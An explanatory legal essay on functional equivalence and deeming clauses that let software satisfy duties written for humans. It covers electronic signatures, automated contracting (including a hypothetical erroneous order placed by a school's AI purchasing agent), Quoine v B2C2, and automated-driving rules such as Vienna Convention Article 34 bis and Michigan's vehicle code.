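# Functional equivalence clauses: laws that let software satisfy duties written for humans

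## What a functional equivalence clause is and what it does

A functional equivalence clause is a legal provision under which software, or what it does, counts as satisfying a requirement written for a human. Many laws require a person to do something, such as sign a contract, drive a car, serve as an aircraft's second pilot or decide a benefit claim. Most of these requirements were written when only a person could do the job, so their drafters never had to say whether a person had to do it or only the result mattered. A legislature that wants to allow software to do these jobs can rewrite each rule, or it can keep the rules and add a clause that treats software as satisfying them. Legislators and regulators have taken the second, shorter route in contracting, driving, aviation and public administration.

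Real clauses come with a lot of history attached, so an invented one is easier to take apart. Suppose a town council passes this ordinance:

> Every warehouse must have a night watchman. For licensing and inspection, a certified alarm system is deemed to satisfy this requirement if the occupier tests it every month. The occupier is responsible for the alarm system.

The alarm is a set of smoke and heat detectors wired to a small computer, whose program determines when to call the fire station.

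### The five parts

The opening sentence states the human requirement, a rule written for a person. The alarm system can take that person's place. The certificate and the monthly test are the conditions, and they provide most of the safety. Without them, a smoke detector with a flat battery would satisfy the law as well as a watchman does.

The clause next states the purposes it covers, which here are licensing and inspection. An inspector can't fine the occupier for lacking a watchman, and the council can't refuse a licence on that ground. But the clause doesn't extend to an insurance policy that offers a lower premium "while a watchman is on duty", or to a lawsuit by the owner of the house next door. When drafters leave the purposes vague, judges have to supply them, which is largely what the old cases on the word "deemed" are about.

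The last part is the responsible person, the human or company legally responsible for what the software does. When a warehouse had a watchman, the watchman or the employer might be held responsible for a fire. An alarm can't be fined or dismissed, so the ordinance names the occupier. Many clauses also need a rule of attribution, which treats the software's act as the act of a particular person. If the alarm calls the fire brigade when there is no fire, the rule treats the call as the occupier's. A clause can sometimes assign responsibility without such a rule. For example, the council could make the occupier pay for the alarm's mistakes without treating them as the occupier's own.

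### What the old rule demanded of the human

Whether software can sensibly replace a human depends on why the law required one. The law may require a form, such as a signature at the foot of a page; a status, such as a driver being present in the vehicle; an act, such as keeping a lookout; or a judgement, such as deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit.

A good night watchman supplies all four. He signs the log book every hour, is on the premises, walks his rounds, and, when he smells burning, works out whether it comes from the loading bay or from a chimney in the next street. Read literally, though, the ordinance requires only the status. A warehouse must *have* a watchman, and one who sleeps from ten until six is still a watchman. Presumably the council wanted him to keep watch.

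Some of these demands are easier to meet with software than others. A form is the easiest, because a signature mostly serves as evidence afterwards, and a computer can produce evidence at least as good. A status is a legal label that a legislature can give to anything, but other rules may depend on that label. If firefighters rely on the watchman to unlock the gate, an alarm that legally counts as a watchman still can't let them in. An act can be measured, for example by comparing how quickly a watchman and a detector each detect smoke. Judgement is the hardest to replace, because people affected by a decision may want reasons, or may want to have dealt with somebody whose mind they could have changed.

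The trap is a clause that equates the software with a status while everyone assumes that the acts and judgements came along with it.

### Broad readings, exemptions and personhood

A council could get alarms into warehouses by other means, and it is easy to mistake these for functional equivalence clauses.

A legislature could do nothing and hope that courts read "watchman" broadly enough to cover an alarm. British judges call a statute "always speaking" when they apply its words to things that did not exist when Parliament chose them. This can work, but it is slow and hard to predict. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v News Corporation UK & Ireland Ltd* (Hamblen and Burrows), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a zero rate of value added tax on "newspapers" extended to editions for e-readers, tablets, smartphones and websites. The "always speaking" principle favoured the publisher,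 but European Union law weighed against it, and the publisher lost. The court heard the case in November 2022, though the disputed editions dated from August 2010 to December 2016. With a functional equivalence clause in the statute, the publisher would have known from the start whether the zero rate covered its digital editions.

The council could instead exempt any warehouse with a certified alarm from the watchman rule. Day to day, this would look much the same, particularly if the exemption carried the same conditions. But an exemption removes the duty to have a watchman, whereas the clause keeps the duty and lets the occupier meet it by other means. This matters when other rules depend on there being a watchman. If a separate bylaw obliges each warehouse's watchman to report blocked hydrants, it would apply to no one in an exempt warehouse, while under the clause someone could at least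 argue that the job has passed to the alarm or to the occupier who uses it.

Legal personhood is a much bigger step than either. A company, as a legal person, can own a building, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit in its own name. The ordinance counts the alarm towards the occupier's duty, but gives it none of these powers and no duties, property or money of its own.

### How far "deemed" reaches

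The word "deemed" makes the ordinance a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat one thing as another for stated purposes, whether or not it is so in fact. Slaw's *Deemed*, a note on a Canadian legal website, gives the example of a law school that puts a "deemed Wednesday" in its calendar to replace a Wednesday lost to a holiday. Lawyers often use the device, and the same note counts 4,141 uses of the word in Canada's Income Tax Act.

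Statutes use the word "deemed" in different ways. In *St Aubyn v Attorney-General* (1952), a House of Lords case about death duties, Lord Radcliffe said that Parliament sometimes uses it to give a word an artificial meaning, sometimes to settle a meaning that was in doubt, and sometimes to give a comprehensive description that includes the obvious, the uncertain and the impossible. The difference matters for software because a court might have reached the same result without a clause that only settles a doubt. An alarm, however, is not a watchman in any ordinary sense, so it counts as one only to the extent that the ordinance says so.

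The Department of Justice Canada's guidance for drafters says that "deem" can also create a presumption, and complains that the word has no clear meaning in ordinary speech. If the council meant only a presumption that contrary evidence could overturn, an inspector might defeat it by showing that the alarm was useless, but if it meant a fiction, the alarm's uselessness wouldn't matter as long as the certificate and the tests were in order.

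The leading case on the limits of such fictions is *Ex parte Walton* (1881). The Bankruptcy Act 1869 allowed a bankrupt tenant's trustee to disclaim a burdensome lease, which was then "deemed to have been surrendered". A real surrender requires the consent of landlord and tenant and ends the lease. Treating the disclaimer as a surrender for every purpose would have released people who were not bankrupt, such as a guarantor who had promised to pay if the tenant could not. Lord Justice James held that a court must find out for what purposes, and between what persons, Parliament meant the fiction to operate. He read the words as applying only between the landlord on one side and the bankrupt, the trustee and the estate on the other. He thought a wider reading would produce "the most grievous injustice, and the most revolting absurdity".

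A majority of the House of Lords approved that reading in 1884, and the point was still in dispute more than a century later. In *Hindcastle Ltd v Barbara Attenborough Associates Ltd and others*, a 1996 appeal reported in Estates Gazette, a 20-year lease of offices on London's Oxford Street had changed hands twice when the last tenant went into liquidation and its liquidator disclaimed the lease. The landlord pursued the original tenant, the next tenant and that tenant's guarantor, and won judgment for just over £50,000. The defendants argued that no rent was due because the lease no longer existed. The Lords held that the disclaimer freed the insolvent company but left everyone else liable as though the lease had continued. Parliament had replaced the words "deemed to have been surrendered" in 1883 with language close to the judges' narrow reading, which suggests that the drafters could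 have stated the limits in the first place.

Judges have also extended legal fictions when the purpose called for it. In *East End Dwellings Co Ltd v Finsbury Borough Council* (1952), the House of Lords had to imagine that a block of flats had been rebuilt and decide whether rent control would have applied to it. Lord Asquith held that anyone bound to treat an imaginary state of affairs as real must also accept its inevitable consequences, and must not allow their "imagination to boggle" at them. In that case, the consequence was freedom from 1939 rents.

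A year later, in *The State of Bombay Vs. Pandurang Vinayak Chaphalkar and Others* (1953), the Supreme Court of India relied on both *Walton* and Lord Asquith to widen a legal fiction. Some builders had started a cinema in Ratnagiri without a permit. A government notice had extended a building ordinance to cinemas there, but an Act had since replaced the ordinance, and a deeming provision carried over the old notices. The High Court held that a notice mentioning only the "ordinance" could not extend the Act to cinemas. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that reading would have left the carry-over with no effect. It conceded that non-lawyers might well be misled.

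The authorities differ on how far to take a legal fiction, as Lord Briggs (2020) acknowledged in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*. His summary is the current British statement of the law. The reach of a fiction depends first on the words of the statute. The court should identify the fiction's purposes and the people it concerns, and apply it only to that extent. It should avoid unjust, absurd or anomalous results unless clear language compels them, but it should accept the inevitable consequences of applying the fiction within its purposes.

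*Fowler* illustrates the method. Martin Fowler, a diver resident in South Africa, worked in British waters, and the court assumed he was an employee. For income tax, a British statute treats employed divers in those waters as if they were carrying on a trade. Under the tax treaty between the two countries, Britain could tax income from employment there, but not the profits of a South African business with no permanent base in Britain. Fowler argued that the statutory fiction made him such a business. The Supreme Court refused to apply the fiction to the treaty. Parliament had created it so that divers, who often paid their own costs, could deduct more expenses, and had not intended to exempt them from British tax.

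The UK Supreme Court had used a more everyday example ten years earlier in *DCC Holdings*, another tax case. A mother tells her teenage daughter, "If you were my age you would see things differently." The daughter is meant to imagine having more experience of life, but not that they are no longer mother and daughter, even though a mother and daughter could hardly be the same age.

If a fire spread from the warehouse to the house next door, neither side in the resulting lawsuit should get far, under these authorities, by relying on the fiction that the warehouse has a watchman. The occupier might argue that having a watchman, the precaution the council chose, shows that the occupier was careful. The neighbour might reply that a watchman would have smelt the smoke, so the occupier must accept the fiction's corollaries and be treated as having known about the fire. But the council made the fiction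 for licensing and inspection, between itself and occupiers, and the neighbour is as much an outsider to it as the guarantor was to the bankrupt's release. Nor does having a watchman inevitably mean that someone would have smelt the smoke, since the watchman could have been asleep.

### The vocabulary of liability

If the fiction does not settle the neighbour's claim, courts must decide it under the ordinary law of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to act as carefully as the law requires. Courts set this required level of care, called the standard of care, by using the reasonable person, an imagined careful person against whom they measure conduct, knowledge or understanding.

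The classic case is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). The defendant had built a haystack near his neighbour's land. Over five weeks he was repeatedly warned that it might ignite, and answered that "he would chance it". It did ignite, and the fire destroyed two of the neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court rejected this, saying that individual judgement varies as much as the length of people's feet and that the rule had to be the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. (Lawyers often call this the birth of the reasonable person, though earlier cases had used the idea.) Because this standard did not depend on what Menlove was thinking, it is at least conceivable to apply it to something without a mind, but the court in 1837 was applying it to a person.

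Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Under a strict rule, the neighbour would have to prove that the fire came from the warehouse and burned the house, and the occupier's perfect record of monthly tests would be no defence. Product liability instead falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product. The dispute would then be about the alarm and what a buyer or bystander could fairly expect of it.

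Suppose a damp bale at the back of the warehouse begins to smoulder at two in the morning. For an hour it gives off a smell that any watchman on his rounds would have followed to its source, but not enough smoke or heat to trigger a detector. By the time the alarm calls the fire station, the house next door is alight. The occupier had a certified system and had tested it that month. The alarm worked as designed, and its certificate did not cover smells. A watchman might have owed somebody a duty to investigate the smell, but none was hired. The occupier keeps the licence under the ordinance, but the question remains whether anyone has failed in a duty.

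## Signatures and contracts made by software

Requirements of form are the easiest of these demands for software to meet, and lawmakers have plenty of experience with them. By the 1990s companies were sending orders and invoices from computer to computer, but many national laws still required a written document, a signature or an original. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to enact, responded in 1996 with the Model Law on Electronic Commerce. By 2024 more than 90 countries had enacted it.

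### What paper is for

UNCITRAL's guide to the law (1999) explains that the drafters took a "functional-equivalent" approach. They identified the basic functions of a paper requirement and accepted any electronic method that served them. They could instead have redefined "writing" to include computer messages, much as an earlier treaty on the sale of goods had done for telegrams and telexes. A country that adopts the law can keep its paper requirements, because the new articles only add another way to meet them.

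UNCITRAL listed eleven purposes that a requirement for writing can serve. A written contract gives evidence that the parties meant to bind themselves, and it makes them think about the consequences. Each side can keep a copy, and a tax inspector can check it years later. But a rule that demanded all eleven would have been stricter than the rules for paper, where a contract counts as writing even if it is in pencil and easy to alter, or is forged. Article 6 therefore requires only that the information be "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". The drafters also considered "durability", which they thought too harsh, and "intelligibility", which they thought too subjective. An email can meet the Article 6 test without making anyone think about the consequences, so countries may exclude requirements whose purpose is to warn people.

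A signature identifies a person, provides certainty that they took part in signing, and ties them to the content. Article 7 makes the first and last of these functions conditions: the electronic method must identify the person and indicate that they approve the information. It doesn't separately require them to take part in signing. That matters little when someone clicks a button, but more when a company's computer signs automatically at night, because the company's approval must then come from something its staff did earlier.

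The method must also be as reliable as was appropriate for the message's purpose, given all the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. The guide lists factors such as the size of the transaction, how often the parties trade, the cost of better methods, and whether anyone has insured against unauthorised messages. A typed name under an email might be enough when firms that trade every week order a box of printer paper, but the sale of a ship between strangers would need a signature that is much harder to forge.

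One weakness of this test is that nobody knows for certain whether a method was good enough until a judge decides. Another is that a party who regrets a deal can argue that its own signature was too insecure to count, even if no one doubts who signed. The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) dealt with the second problem. Under the Convention, a method also passes if it demonstrably did identify the signer and show the signer's intention. (The drafters replaced "approval" with "intention" because people, such as witnesses, sometimes sign documents they don't approve of.)

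Some legislatures wanted more certainty than a sliding test gives. UNCITRAL distinguishes a minimalist approach, which recognises any technology that meets a neutral test, from technology-specific and two-tiered approaches. The European Union uses the two-tiered approach. Courts there can't reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" signature, which requires a certified device and an identity check, automatically has the effect of a handwritten one.

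The requirement for an original was the hardest of the three to adapt to electronic messages. If an original is the object on which information was first recorded, the recipient of an electronic message never has one, because they always receive a copy. But traders demand originals of documents such as weight certificates and inspection reports mostly because alterations are harder to spot in a copy. Article 8 therefore requires a reliable assurance that the information has remained complete and unaltered since it was first put in final form. It allows routine additions, such as the data that computers attach in transmission, which the guide compares to the envelope and stamp used to send a paper original.

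### Agreement when nobody reads the contract

A message that meets these tests satisfies only a requirement of form. A contract also needs agreement, which lawyers traditionally find in an offer and an acceptance. Under Article 11 of the 1996 law, both can be electronic messages. The guide acknowledges that there was doubt about whether the parties intend anything when computers generate those messages without immediate human involvement.

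Suppose a small school does its purchasing through an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction. The office manager tells it to order 10 classroom chairs at £80 each, but it orders 1,000. The wholesaler's software accepts the order within seconds on a Friday evening, and nobody at the school or the wholesaler sees it until Monday. If the order is binding, the school owes £80,000 instead of £800.

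Courts were dealing with contracts made through unattended machines long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007, an English judge took a similar view of software that priced insurance and issued policies by criteria the insurers had set, so the insurers had to honour policies they didn't yet know about. In both cases, the business agreed in advance by deciding to use the machine. That is easy to accept for a ticket machine, whose owner has chosen the price. It is harder to accept when a school's AI agent orders 1,000 chairs, because the school chose to use the agent but didn't choose the order.

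Article 13 of the 1996 law nonetheless attributes the order to the school. As between sender and recipient, it deems a message to be the sender's if it came from a system programmed by the sender, or on the sender's behalf, to operate automatically. The text itself contains the limit on persons, which a judge had to supply in *Walton*. The wholesaler may then treat the message as what the school intended to send, unless it should have known that the transmission had introduced an error. The extra zeros were in the order before it was sent, so on a literal reading this exception doesn't help the school. However, the relevant paragraph may not be in force where the school is. UNCITRAL (2026) reports that countries have not widely enacted it, perhaps because it allocates risk between the parties, which is a matter for contract law.

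The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) is a model statute that nearly every American state has enacted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without an individual's review. An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by freely clicking a button that they have reason to know will complete a purchase. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, which is a tool of whoever employs it. The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that later ones might learn from experience and left courts to interpret the definition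 accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Under 15 USC 7001(h), no one can deny legal effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". State law generally determines whether it is. Under the uniform act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the commentary, includes the actions of the person's electronic agent.

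In most of America, the school has probably made a contract, and section 14 leaves its terms to ordinary contract law. To get out of it, the school would have to plead mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, a party can avoid a contract over its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake seriously harms that party and the party did not bear the risk of it. The school must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the wholesaler caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The wholesaler would presumably reply that the school accepted the risk by letting an AI agent shop without a spending limit.

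The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because these programs are not agents in the legal sense. If a school's purchasing officer is told to buy 10 chairs and orders 1,000 from a wholesaler, the officer has exceeded their actual authority. The school is generally liable only if it led the wholesaler to believe that the officer could place such an order. Software is a tool and has no authority to exceed, so the school can't use this defense if its software makes the same mistake. In practice the difference may be small, since giving someone the title of purchasing officer is often enough to make a wholesaler believe they can place the order.

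The 2005 Convention applies between businesses in different countries, and 18 countries were parties to it by 2024. Under Article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because no natural person reviewed each action of the automated systems or the resulting contract. Article 14 adds a right to correct mistakes. If the office manager had typed two zeros too many on the wholesaler's website, and the site offered no chance to correct the entry, the school could withdraw the mistaken part. It would have to notify the wholesaler as soon as possible and must not have used the chairs or gained any material benefit from them.

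Article 14 protects only a natural person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's system. If the school gives the job to its AI agent, it can still make contracts but loses the protection against slips. The uniform act's rule on correcting errors is also limited to individuals. The school would also be unprotected if the office manager had mistyped the instruction to the school's own agent, because the error would not have been in a message exchanged with the wholesaler's system.

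### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that, because of the word "necessary", a system can meet this definition even if a human is supervising it. The system may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic, like much current AI. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", which might have implied that software has a will of its own.

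The drafters also departed from the method of 1996. The guide says that the law contains no functional-equivalence provisions because the drafters did not try to identify what purpose human involvement in a contract serves or how a system might serve it. Instead, under Article 5, nobody can deny a contract validity solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. Software can still take the place of a human reviewer under this rule, but it doesn't have to meet any standard to do so, whereas an electronic signature must be appropriately reliable. For example, a software purchasing agent that gets every tenth order wrong can form contracts as validly as a flawless one, unless some other law restricts its use.

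The law sets no quality test for the software, so it matters who bears the consequences of its errors. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attribution. The school and the wholesaler might agree, for instance, that an order above £5,000 counts as the school's only once a named employee has confirmed it. Without an agreement, an action is attributable to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The 1996 law attributed actions to whoever programmed the system or had it programmed, but businesses now commonly use systems that other companies design and run. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the nature of the contract and usual trade practice.

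The school deployed the agent, instructed it and was going to receive the chairs, so the order is the school's, even if the school rents the agent from a software company and does not know how it works. The Model Law does not affect any claim the school may have against that company. The school cannot deny attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Attribution under Article 7 establishes whose action the order was, while other rules determine its legal consequences.

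Article 8 is one of those other rules, though countries may leave it out. It prevents a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if two conditions are met. The first is that the party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it. The second is that the other party knew, or a reasonable person in the same situation would have known, that it was not expected.

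Under Article 8, the school's case depends on facts that perhaps neither computer checked. If the school has 200 pupils and has bought about ten chairs from this wholesaler every summer, a reasonable wholesaler should probably have realised that something was wrong. If this is the school's first order, and its trading name could belong to a furniture dealer, the wholesaler had no reason to suspect anything. If the school succeeds, the wholesaler can't rely on the order, but the school presumably still doesn't get ten chairs, because nobody placed an order for ten.

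The first condition could become harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents. If such agents are known to misread quantities, the wholesaler can argue that the school should have expected a mistake like this one. The guide says that information about a system's design and operation may be relevant, but adds that users may not readily understand it. An agent supplier that publishes honest error rates might therefore weaken its customers' defence. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the school could have expected this particular order, rather than errors in general. The article's wording supports that reading.

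Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so a wholesaler's standard terms could make customers bear every error made by their own systems. Some of the people who prepared the law thought that Article 8 was unnecessary because existing rules on mistake could cover these errors, and that it might even interfere with those rules. Article 8 also creates a special rule for one medium, which UNCITRAL generally tries to avoid in its texts. A human buyer who makes the same mistake has to rely on the ordinary law.

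A model law binds no one until a legislature enacts it, but businesses can put similar rules in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working on a set of terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026. That month, UNCITRAL's secretariat also published an outline of a single text that would combine the commission's electronic-commerce laws. In it, the secretariat suggests that the 2024 attribution rule could also become the default for non-contractual messages from automated systems.

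### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal handled a similar accident without any special statute. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly placing orders so that others had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, its staff changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed these orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders.

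B2C2 traded on the exchange through software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from those on the exchange. In case there weren't enough, Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, when few other orders were left, the software offered to sell ether at roughly the fallback price.

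Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts at the prices then on offer, calculated that their collateral was too small, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, citing a term that made filled orders irreversible.

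Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one party to a contract. In Singapore, such a mistake makes a contract void at common law if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. Equity can also release the mistaken party if the other should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Because no human at B2C2 had known that the trades were happening, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

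The Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one that the knowledge that mattered was that of Boonen, who wrote B2C2's trading program. The program was deterministic, so it could only do what he had written it to do. The court therefore considered whether, when he set the fallback price, Boonen knew or had reason to know that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and meant to take advantage of that. The court also counted knowledge acquired later, up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise a trader could discover an error and profit by leaving the program running.

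B2C2 won on this point. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software working and protect the company if something unexpected happened, without thinking in detail about how anyone might come to pay it. The majority added that the two traders had made no mistake about the terms. The programs had worked as designed, and the traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail.

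Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this approach ignored the best evidence of a mistake, the circumstances of the trades themselves. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. Boonen in effect showed this when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept the results of every obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would have harmed no third party. He gave little weight to Quoine's fault, because the same thing could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

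The majority considered it artificial to imagine a human examining trades that the parties had deliberately left to computers. The parties could have bargained for a right to review the trades but had not. The majority's approach gives traders certainty, and they can write cancellation rules into their contracts. But Mance's approach is closer to how courts treat people, who usually can't hold someone to an offer they know is a mistake. Under the majority's approach, a company can avoid that knowledge by having no one monitor its trades.

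The school has one advantage over Quoine's traders because its agent disobeyed the office manager's instructions, and the resulting error concerns the quantity, which is certainly a term of the contract. The school would probably still lose under the majority's test, because whoever programmed the wholesaler's software knew that some customers want 1,000 chairs and didn't write it to exploit customers who order that many by mistake. Mance's test might help, but a large order is much less obviously wrong than a price 250 times too high, so the school would again need its record of small purchases.

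The timing of the contract could also save it. Under the wholesaler's terms, there may be no contract until the chairs leave the warehouse. In that case, an employee who reads the order on Monday, realises it must be a mistake and ships the chairs anyway has the knowledge that Boonen lacked. If the contract was already complete on Friday evening, what the employee realises on Monday comes too late under the majority's rule.

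The majority in *Quoine* could trace B2C2's price back to Boonen because the program was deterministic. Suppose instead that the wholesaler takes orders through an AI agent, which logs an order for 1,000 chairs as strange for a school of this size and then accepts it. No programmer anticipated the order, and no employee has read the log. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. When UNCITRAL was preparing the 2024 law, one suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used. UNCITRAL did not include that rule, and left judges to decide how to establish a party's state of mind.

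## Software as the driver of a car

Traffic laws were written for vehicles with a person in the driver's seat. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic codes, uses the word "driver" more than 140 times in 56 articles (Vellinga, 2019, *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*). Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. Governments spent almost twenty years discussing how these rules apply to increasingly automated cars.

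### Rival readings of "driver"

The convention defines a driver as "any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle" and also includes people who guide cattle. When governments were drafting the earlier Geneva convention of 1949, the French representative objected that a definition like this didn't define the word.

In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes the resulting disagreement at the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both conventions. He reports that some governments thought that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated cars have none. Others thought that a human who picks the destination, or can tell the car to stop, has enough control to be its driver. A third view was that the conventions were not written with automated driving in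 mind, so the requirement did not apply to it. Smith mentions only in a footnote the idea that the software itself might be the driver.

Vellinga argues that an automated car has no driver under either convention. Dutch courts have interpreted "driver" broadly, holding that a passenger who pulls the handbrake is at that moment the driver, as is someone who walks beside a car and steers it through the open window. But these people all immediately affected the car's speed or direction, which a passenger who only chooses a destination does not. The software does, but it isn't a person. Vellinga rules out companies too, because the conventions expect a driver to hold a permit and to be physically and mentally fit.

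This seems the most natural reading, but it was awkward for governments that wanted automated cars. The 1968 convention is fairly easy to amend, but the 1949 convention changes only if two-thirds of its parties actively accept an amendment, which has never happened. In 2020 it had 99 parties, 47 of which also belonged to the later convention. If those governments conceded that the 1968 text needed changing, they would have trouble explaining why driverless cars complied with nearly identical words from 1949.

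### Article 34 bis, phrase by phrase

Their solution was a new article, 34 bis, which came into force in July 2022. Britain had not accepted it when the government put the text before Parliament in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021).

Article 34 bis addresses one of the convention's many rules, "the requirement that every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". The convention also forbids drivers to be distracted, for example, and the article doesn't specify who takes over this duty or whether anyone needs to.

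Under the article, the requirement that a car have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied", so it remains in place, but the software does not become a driver. The text in force since July 2022, published on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, still defines a driver as "any person who drives". A car controlled by software may therefore meet the requirement without having a driver.

The word "deemed" also let the governments set aside their disagreement. Lord Radcliffe noted that the word can impose an artificial meaning or merely remove a doubt. Governments that thought driverless cars broke the 1968 convention can read Article 34 bis in the first way, and those that thought the cars were always lawful can read it in the second. Smith reports that the ambiguity was deliberate, because the second reading protects the argument that the 1949 convention needs no amendment. The drafters had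 a model in a 2016 amendment, which deemed certain driver-assistance systems to conform with the rule about control.

The fiction lasts only "while the vehicle is using an automated driving system", so the car needs a human driver again once the system stops driving. Under the new definitions, such a system must exercise sustained "dynamic control", which includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A system that steers but relies on a human to watch the road doesn't qualify.

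The system must also comply with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their parts, and domestic legislation on operation. These conditions serve the same purpose as the certificate and monthly test in the warehouse ordinance, except that the convention leaves each country to write its own, so countries with strict rules and countries with lax ones can both rely on the article. If a car's software doesn't meet the local rules, the legal fiction that the car has a driver no longer applies, and on the strict reading the car violates Article 8 whenever it moves.

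Finally, the article has effect only in the territory of the country whose rules apply. If a car lawfully drives itself to a border and crosses with the system still engaged, the second country's law determines whether it still counts as having a driver. The limit is odd for a treaty meant to make international traffic easier, but governments were unlikely to accept each other's software without examining it.

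### NHTSA's letter to Google

The United States belongs only to the 1949 convention, so Article 34 bis does not apply there. American regulators faced a narrower question in November 2015, when Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, how those standards applied to a car it was designing with no steering wheel or pedals. Many of the standards specify where equipment must go relative to the driver, whom the regulations define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car, or apply it to the software. For some rules, Google proposed treating the front left seat as the driver's position.

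In its reply, NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver. If no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". But Google still had to show that its software met standards written for a human. The brake standard required a foot control. NHTSA noted Google's assurance that the car would stop safely, but said it could not use interpretation to override the rule's plain words. The headlamp standard raised the same difficulty because it required a switch worked by a movement of the driver's "hand or foot". Warning lights had to be visible to the driver, and NHTSA agreed that this now meant visible to the software. However, it had no test for whether a computer could detect them, so it could not conclude that the car complied. NHTSA did confirm that no standard expressly required a steering wheel.

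NHTSA explained that an interpretation can clarify a rule but can't change its clear language. Where interpretation wasn't enough, Google would have to apply for exemptions or wait for new rules. The agency also limited its answer to the facts in Google's letter and reserved the right to change its mind. When a court or agency updates the meaning of an old word without a clause from the legislature, software will often count as the driver but fail every rule that mentions the driver's body.

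Vellinga doubts that NHTSA's reading would work for traffic law, because traffic law gives the driver rights and duties, while a technical standard mostly uses the driver as a reference point for placing switches and lights.

### What it means to "satisfy electronically"

Since December 2016, section 665 of the *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) has treated an engaged system that needs no human operator as the vehicle's driver for determining whether the vehicle complied with traffic law. Under state law, the system is also "deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator", including those a human would perform with their feet.

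The drafters probably meant that software may use electronic commands where a human driver would use physical actions. If a state rule requires the driver to apply a brake with the foot, an electronic command to the brakes is enough. However, in *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016), a Robohub article about the bills then before the legislature, Smith pointed out that this isn't what the words most naturally mean. On their face, they deem the system to satisfy every requirement of physical action, whether or not it achieves the same result.

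The literal reading can't be right, because stopping at a red light is a physical act, and a robotaxi that drove through one would legally have stopped. The first half of the clause makes the system the driver so that someone can determine whether it obeyed the traffic laws, which would be pointless if the second half guaranteed that it always had. A court that looked for the purpose of the fiction, as the British judges did in *Fowler*, would presumably limit the phrase to acts that the system achieves by electronic means. The legislature could have avoided the problem by adding a few words to that effect.

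The phrase has spread anyway. New York State Senate's *S. 10473*, a 2026 bill to allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028, uses nearly the same words. It also exempts these cars from section 1226 of the state's traffic law, which requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel. That exemption would be unnecessary if software satisfied all physical acts electronically, so the drafters may not have wanted to rely on the phrase.

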